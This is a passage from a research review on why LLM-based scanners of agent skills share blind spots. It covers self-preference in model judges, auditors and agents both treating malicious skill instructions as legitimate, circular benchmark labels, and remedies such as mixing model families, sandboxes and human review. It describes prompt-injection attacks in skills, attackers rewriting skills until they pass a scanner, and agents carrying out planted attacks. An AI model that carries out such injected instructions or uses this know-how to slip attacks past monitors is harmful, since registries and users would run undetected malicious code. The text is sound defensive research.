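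On exams and rubrics, models' misses overlap far more than unrelated errors would. Their misses in security audits should therefore overlap too, but a registry can't use a correlation measured on exam questions to estimate how many malicious skills will get past two particular scanners. Attackers could also make the overlap worse by privately running an open-source scanner and rewriting a skill until it passes. The more that scanner's misses overlap with another's, the more likely the rewritten skill is to pass both.

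### When the same model writes and reviews the code

A model that makes a mistake while writing code may make the same mistake while reviewing it. For example, a model writing the file-counting script from the section on static analysis might reject only an empty file name, wrongly treating that check as sufficient. If the same model later reviews the script, it may repeat the error and pass the flaw.

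Studies of models as judges support this idea. Earlier work found that models favour their own output, and Goel and colleagues tested whether they also favour other models that make similar mistakes. Nine models judged answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers, and every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. When they controlled for the judged model's accuracy, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test.

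This bias can occur even when a model doesn't recognise its own work or that of related models. Kim and colleagues scored models by whether their answers matched a judge model's answers, so a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company.

Findings about exam answers may not carry over to code, and the evidence from security is less clear. In Oliveira and Fiser's search of MCP servers, a model from another company rejected a far larger share of the proposed flaws than the model that had proposed them did. Self-preference would produce this difference, but the second model also had tools for reading the source code, which could explain much of it.

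Mecca and colleagues provide a rough comparison for malicious skills. They tested four scanners with both Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as the auditing model. The test skills were 180 that they generated, with attacks written by DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 165 from an independent benchmark, with attacks written by people. The table gives the share of attacks that each scanner definitely identified.

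| Scanner | Sonnet, DeepSeek's attacks | DeepSeek, its own attacks | Sonnet, independent attacks | DeepSeek, independent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillSecurer | 100% | 91.7% | 100% | 97.0% |
| SkillSpector | 99.4% | 75.0% | 98.8% | 91.5% |
| Cisco | 93.9% | 78.3% | 78.8% | 81.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 53.9% | 51.7% | 47.3% | 40.6% |

In three of the four scanners, DeepSeek did worse relative to Sonnet on attacks that DeepSeek had written than on independent ones. The largest difference was in SkillSpector, where DeepSeek trailed Sonnet by about 24 percentage points on its own attacks and seven on the independent ones. DeepSeek may have had trouble recognising its own attacks as attacks. But the generated attacks may also have been harder, which would probably cause more trouble for the weaker model whoever wrote them.

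Another comparison shows no such pattern. A version of Qwen3.5 wrote most of the attacks in MalSkillBench. Yang and colleagues ran Skill Vetter on 150 of MalSkillBench's generated attacks and on 150 from SkillTrustBench. On the MalSkillBench attacks, the scanner missed an average of 22.7 with Qwen3.6 and 20.3 with DeepSeek. On the SkillTrustBench attacks, it missed 8.7 with Qwen3.6 and 5.7 with DeepSeek. The gap between the two models was about the same on both sets, whereas it should have been larger on MalSkillBench if Qwen3.6 were especially weak against attacks written by its predecessor.

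There is good evidence that models favor their own answers when acting as judges. It does not establish whether this self-preference also makes a model miss more flaws in its own code, or by how much.

### When the auditor and the agent misread the same text

An auditing model checks whether a skill's instructions are acceptable, and an agent later either follows or rejects them. If both treat a malicious instruction as an ordinary part of the task, the auditor passes the skill and the agent carries out the attack. Text that can manipulate an agent may also manipulate an auditing model.

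Yang and colleagues found that auditors trusted skills much as an agent would. AI-Infra-Guard dismissed a prompt injection warning about a skill called infrastructure-monitoring because it treated SKILL.md as trusted instructions rather than as text an attacker might have written. Agents normally make that assumption so that they can use skills, but an auditor's job is to question it. Another skill, for summarising YouTube videos, included instructions for users to copy a script from an outside site and run it. DeepSeek treated this as a normal installation step and reported no threat.

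In the closest experiment, Mecca and colleagues attacked five skills that SkillSecurer, running on Claude Sonnet 5, had flagged. They ran each skill with agents on six models. Sonnet 5 never carried out an attack, but each of the other five models carried out at least one.

That fits the idea that a model judges skills similarly as an auditor and as an agent, but the experiment covers only skills that Sonnet had flagged. A test for shared failures would also have to include skills that Sonnet had wrongly passed and check whether a Sonnet agent was more likely to fall for them than agents running other models.

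Recognising a risk and avoiding it are also different abilities. For two of the five skills, every model described the risk in its notes, but some still carried out the attack. An auditor that uses the same model as the agent could therefore catch attacks that the agent would carry out. The agent also won't necessarily carry out an attack that the auditor misses. These studies don't measure how often both fail on the same skill.

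### Gaps from shared training and policy

Two models can share a blind spot because they learned from the same material. Spiro suggests this explains the forecasting results, since developers train their models on much of the same public internet and fine-tune them with similar methods, but did not test the explanation. Goel and colleagues found that mistakes were more alike among instruction-tuned models, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't identify a cause.

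In one case, part of the connection is public. According to Rao and Callison-Burch, the Decider's developers built it on a Qwen model and used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to label some of its training examples. Their comparison also included GPT-5.6 Luna, which is closely related to Sol. A company that chose the Decider and Luna as independent judges might not realise that the Decider was trained partly on labels from a model so similar to Luna. Rao and Callison-Burch can't say how much this connection contributed to the shared errors.

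Models can also share a definition of security problems that leaves out some attacks. Skill Vetter detected instructions that biased an agent's evaluations toward one vendor but classified them as a quality problem. AI-Infra-Guard detected instructions that biased company valuations but dismissed them as a compliance issue. In Guo and colleagues' test, Cisco's scanner and AI-Infra-Guard both did worst on attacks that put biased or false content into an agent's answers. If the agent's developer also sees security mainly as protecting files and passwords, the agent's safeguards may allow the same attacks. Built-in safeguards that make models refuse to audit could also affect several auditors at once.

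Policy gaps may be easier to fix than gaps in training, because the people who run an auditor can tell it what counts as a problem. Yang and colleagues added two instructions to Skill Vetter's prompt, aimed at the mistakes they had found. They tested the original and revised prompts with three models on three sets of skills. Misses fell in six of the nine combinations and rose in the other three. On 154 malicious skills from a benchmark they had not used in their analysis, DeepSeek's misses fell from 103 to 65 on average and GPT-5.4's from 52 to 32, but Qwen3.6's rose from 109 to 114.

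### Circular evaluation

An evaluation is circular if its labels depend on the auditor being tested or on a similar model. ClawHub's dataset has this problem because ClawScan's model receives findings from SkillSpector, which is also partly model-based, before it produces its verdict.

If an evaluator treats every suspicious or malicious verdict from ClawScan as correct, the counts published by Koc and colleagues give SkillSpector a recall of 75%, compared with 13% for VirusTotal and 12% for static analysis. SkillSpector may be much better at finding the problems that ClawScan looks for. But ClawScan may also have relied on SkillSpector's findings, or the two models may have made the same mistakes independently. The dataset can't distinguish between these explanations.

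Koc and colleagues warn about this circularity, and they focus on how often the scanners differ because it can't inflate disagreement. The problem would return if someone trained a new scanner on the dataset, a use they encourage. That scanner would learn to classify the harmful skills ClawScan missed as harmless, and a test on the same labels would count those errors as correct.

ClawHub could measure part of the effect cheaply by running ClawScan twice on a random sample of skills, once with SkillSpector's findings and once without. The size of any shift toward SkillSpector's conclusions when its findings are included would show how much they influence ClawScan's verdicts. People would still have to label some of the skills to find mistakes that both models make on their own.

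The creators of MalSkillBench and SkillSecurer avoided the most direct form of circularity by giving different models different jobs.

| Job | MalSkillBench | SkillSecurer's generated set |
|---|---|---|
| Write the attacks | Qwen3.5, modified so that it doesn't refuse | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Confirm or score them | Sandbox records and GPT-5.4-mini | Text matching, with a model for unclear cases |
| Audit the skills | 12 scanner configurations | Four scanners, mainly on Claude Sonnet 5 |

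Guo and colleagues deliberately used one model to write the attacks and a different one to judge them. Mecca and colleagues ruled out using Sonnet 5 to write attacks because it was already their auditor, and they had GPT-5.6 Sol judge the other scanners' findings.

Some overlap remains in both MalSkillBench and SkillSecurer. GPT-5.4-mini judged MalSkillBench's instruction-only attacks and also powered two of the scanners under test. DeepSeek planted its attacks only in skills that SkillSecurer had passed.

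The choice of models to write the attacks also limits both tests. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash all refused to write attacks for Mecca and colleagues. Guo and colleagues used a modified model because ordinary ones refuse most such requests. Each test therefore contains mainly the kinds of attack that one open-weight model tends to write. A scanner could do well on both and still miss attacks that people or other models would devise.

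### Which remedies reduce joint misses

**Another model family.** In the test on 265 code changes, the best model, Grok 4.6, missed 58 flaws. The other seven models together found 35 of those, which raised combined recall from 78% to 91%. Adding models therefore helps, though far less than it would if their errors were unrelated. Some of the gain may be due to chance, because running Grok again might also have found some of the flaws it missed. Nobody counted the false alarms from all eight models.

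Results from other tasks are less encouraging. Rao and Callison-Burch found that no jury of models was clearly more accurate than its best member. They also tried having a decision model answer first and pass uncertain cases to a language model. With the cheaper language models, this was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even when they used the correct answers to choose the cut-off.

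The effect of a new model also depends on the scanner. On one set of skills from public registries, AI-Infra-Guard's F1 score was 0.79 with Qwen3.6 but only 0.16 with DeepSeek. Cisco's scanner scored about 0.89 with both models but only 0.50 with GPT-5.4. A registry would need to test the exact combinations of scanner and model it plans to use.

Asking the same model a different question can reveal problems it missed the first time. In Shi and colleagues' test on MCP tools, reversing the question caught every mismatch that the first wording had missed, but it also raised more false alarms.

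The results from Mecca and colleagues are consistent with this. SkillSpector and Cisco's scanner give the model different instructions. When both used DeepSeek, SkillSpector missed 45 of the 180 generated attacks and Cisco's scanner missed 39. Mecca and colleagues break these misses down by nine attack types, which limits how many attacks both scanners could have missed. For example, SkillSpector missed 11 of the 20 supply chain attacks, but Cisco's scanner caught all 20.

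The two scanners both missed at most 25 attacks, based on the largest possible overlap for each attack type. Together they caught at least 86% of the attacks, compared with 75% and 78% separately. A different scanner caught many of the missed attacks even though the same model, DeepSeek, was both author and auditor. Because every skill contained an attack, the test can't measure how many extra false alarms the combination would raise.

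A more thorough procedure can also find flaws that several models miss. Anthropic's Defending Code harness found six of the 23 flaws that all eight models had missed, though an ordinary second run might also have found some of those six.

A record of what a skill did should help when auditors misread its text in the same way. In Truong-Le and colleagues' test, adding sandbox evidence cut the auditing system's misses from 26 of 80 malicious skills to 17, so at most 17 can have escaped the system both with and without that evidence. The limits described earlier still apply, including that a model's own comments were part of the evidence.

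**Human review.** Xiong and Zhang's annotators flagged 24% of the ClawHub skills that all three scanners had passed. This is the most direct evidence here that people can find problems several automatic auditors miss. But the study treats the annotators' labels as correct, so it can't show how many problems the annotators and the scanners all missed.

People's labels can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had confirmed as malicious. They agreed that only 95 were malicious, judged 34 harmless, and classed the other 28 as risky or suspicious without clear malicious intent. They also removed duplicates from MalSkillBench's 703 wild skills, which left 193, and confirmed 148 of those as malicious. The groups may have applied different standards of intent, but the disagreement is large enough to change a scanner's measured error rates.

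Models learn from human writing, so people may share some of the models' blind spots. Spiro found that human forecasters and the models tended to err on the same topics on questions from before ChatGPT's release, with a correlation of 0.87. This is weak evidence because it rests on only five topics and the resemblance disappeared on later questions.

### A paired test for shared blind spots

Researchers could test whether auditors miss attacks because they share blind spots or because the attacks are hard to detect. Two models, A and B, would each plant the same kinds of attack in copies of the same harmless skills, and each model would then audit all the copies and the originals. The miss rates below are invented to illustrate how to read the results.

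| Auditor | Attacks written by A | Attacks written by B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% missed | 10% missed |
| Model B | 12% missed | 14% missed |

On average, the models miss 17% of their own attacks and 11% of each other's, a gap of six percentage points. Comparing these averages cancels out differences in auditor skill and attack difficulty because each auditor and each attack writer appears once in both. If A's attacks were harder, B would have missed more of them too. Mecca and colleagues' results don't allow this comparison because Sonnet wrote no attacks. Adding human-written attacks would show whether both models have trouble with attacks that neither would write.

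The same skills could test whether a model that misses an attack as an auditor is also more likely to carry it out as an agent. The researchers would run each altered skill in a sandbox with agents on both models and record whether each agent carried out the attack. They could then compare how often A's agent and B's agent carried out the attacks that A had missed as an auditor. Because one model may be more obedient in general, they would make the same comparison for the attacks that A had caught. If A's failures as auditor and agent are linked, its agent would exceed B's by a wider margin on the missed attacks than on the caught ones.

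To compare remedies, the researchers would start with the attacks that the first auditor missed and try several second auditors on them:

- the same model with the same question again
- the same model with a different question
- another model with the original question
- a sandbox run
- a person who hasn't seen any verdict

The plain repeat shows how many misses a second attempt would recover by chance, so the other methods should count as remedies for a shared blind spot only if they recover more. The researchers should also adjust each automatic method to flag about the same share of the harmless originals, because a method could otherwise recover more misses just by flagging more skills. Human reviewers should receive the missed attacks and harmless originals in random order, and the researchers should report the reviewers' false alarms too.

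Such a test needs many attacks, because a remedy can be judged only on the attacks the first auditor misses. If the first auditor missed 10% of 1,000 attacks and a second auditor caught 45 of those 100, the 95% confidence interval for the second auditor's success rate on them would be about 36% to 55%. With 180 attacks, the size of Mecca and colleagues' generated set, the same miss rate would leave only 18 misses, and catching eight of them would give an interval of about 25% to 66%.
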